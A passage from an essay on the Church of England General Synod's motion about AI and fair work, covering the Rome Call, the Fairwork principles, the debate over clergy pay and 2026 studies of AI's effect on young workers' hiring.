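- endorsed the Rome Call, which the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life, technology firms and an Italian ministry had launched in 2020;
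- endorsed the five Fairwork principles;
- encouraged all parishes, dioceses and other Church organisations to pay employees at least the living wage, and to have regard to work-life balance and dignity at work;
- asked the Faith and Order Commission and the Mission and Public Affairs Committee to advise on what makes work purposeful, dignified and fair, including how the changes affect women, what the Bible teaches about work, and ideas such as a basic income.

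Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, had added the Rome Call to the motion by amendment. He later signed it, according to the Diocese of Oxford's *Church of England joins Rome's Call for AI Ethics following Synod pledge*. The Bishop of Leeds, Nick Baines, thought the motion was taking in everything that seemed relevant, and wanted members to be positive about AI as well.

Marcus Walker, a London priest, made the sharpest attack, accusing the Church of "gross hypocrisy" (Church Times, *General Synod digest*, 2024). He said the Church was in no position to lecture other employers, because any priest on a stipend who worked more than 50 hours a week earned less than the minimum wage, and because it treated unpaid clergy as free labour.

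Rebecca Chapman, a lay member from Southwark, proposed the living-wage clause so that the Church would deal with its own faults before criticising others. The Synod accepted it over an objection that some parishes could not afford it. But the clause covers "employees", and most Church of England clergy are legally office-holders, so it does not help the priests Walker was talking about. In the same motion, members endorsed Fairwork's principles, which apply to workers however the law classifies them. The clause treats clergy much as a platform would treat its couriers if it excluded them from a pay promise because they were contractors. Members rejected Chapman's second amendment, on the treatment of the national Church's staff, after the bishop in charge of the restructuring programme said that another review would duplicate work already under way.

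Walker's charge makes it easier for a platform to ignore the Church, but the Synod could still be right about algorithms, since a bad employer can recognise an unfair dismissal.

Robert Innes, who chaired the Faith and Order Commission, warned members that the commission was not "a standing army of theologians". Nye had foreseen the problem and suggested that staff republish six essays on work from a 2011 issue of *Crucible*, a journal of Christian social ethics, with a new section on technology. In October 2025 the Faith and Public Life team produced a new issue instead. Brown, who had retired by then, wrote none of its three main essays.

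Fremont-Brown summarises the following arguments in his editorial. Becky Plummer argues that AI could worsen in-work poverty and erode the relationships that make many jobs fulfilling, which is Nye's worry about the carer on a larger scale. Cross connects the Fairwork principles with biblical teaching on paying people fairly and on time, and criticises companies that resist or evade regulation. Kathryn Pritchard addresses the Synod's request about women, warning that if the data behind AI leave out women's work, the technology may make that work invisible too.

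### Fewer jobs, or fewer first jobs

Nye did not forecast the number of jobs, but others in the Church did. Cross (2020), in *Gig-economy workers are not computers*, suggested that this industrial revolution might be the first to eliminate more well-paid jobs than it creates. His background paper for the Synod repeated the fear that technology would destroy more jobs than it replaced.

The Bishop of Oxford told the Lords in June 2026 that "work is not merely an instrument" (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Oxford takes part in debate on role of AI in society*, 2026). He was replying to Elon Musk's prediction that AI will put an end to jobs, and he rejected the view, held by some, that a world without jobs would be welcome if everyone still had enough to live on. Many workers seem less sure. In a January 2021 YouGov poll for Bickley and Ridpath, 33% agreed that work is just a way of earning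 life's necessities, and only 16% said they did really meaningful things at work. This might mean that work matters less than the bishop thinks, or that many jobs are bad.

Some of the employment studies of 2026 are worrying for young people, though none shows a general collapse. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI* (2026) that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026),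 youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else may explain at least part of the drop.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, 2026) reports that the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. They attributed the gap to employers not hiring people, rather than to layoffs, and named AI only as a possible cause.

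So far, Bickley and Ridpath's doubts about mass job losses have held up better than Cross's fear of them. That could change, because employment figures lag behind the technology and AI is improving quickly. Young people may also have been right to worry more than others. In the 2021 poll, 28% of those aged 18 to 24 feared for their jobs because of technology, compared with 18% of all respondents.

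If the damage falls mainly on people looking for a first job, Fairwork's management rule will do little for them. The rule covers unfair hiring and gives a courier the right to ask why the platform locked her out, but a graduate has no decision to appeal if the job she might have had was never advertised.
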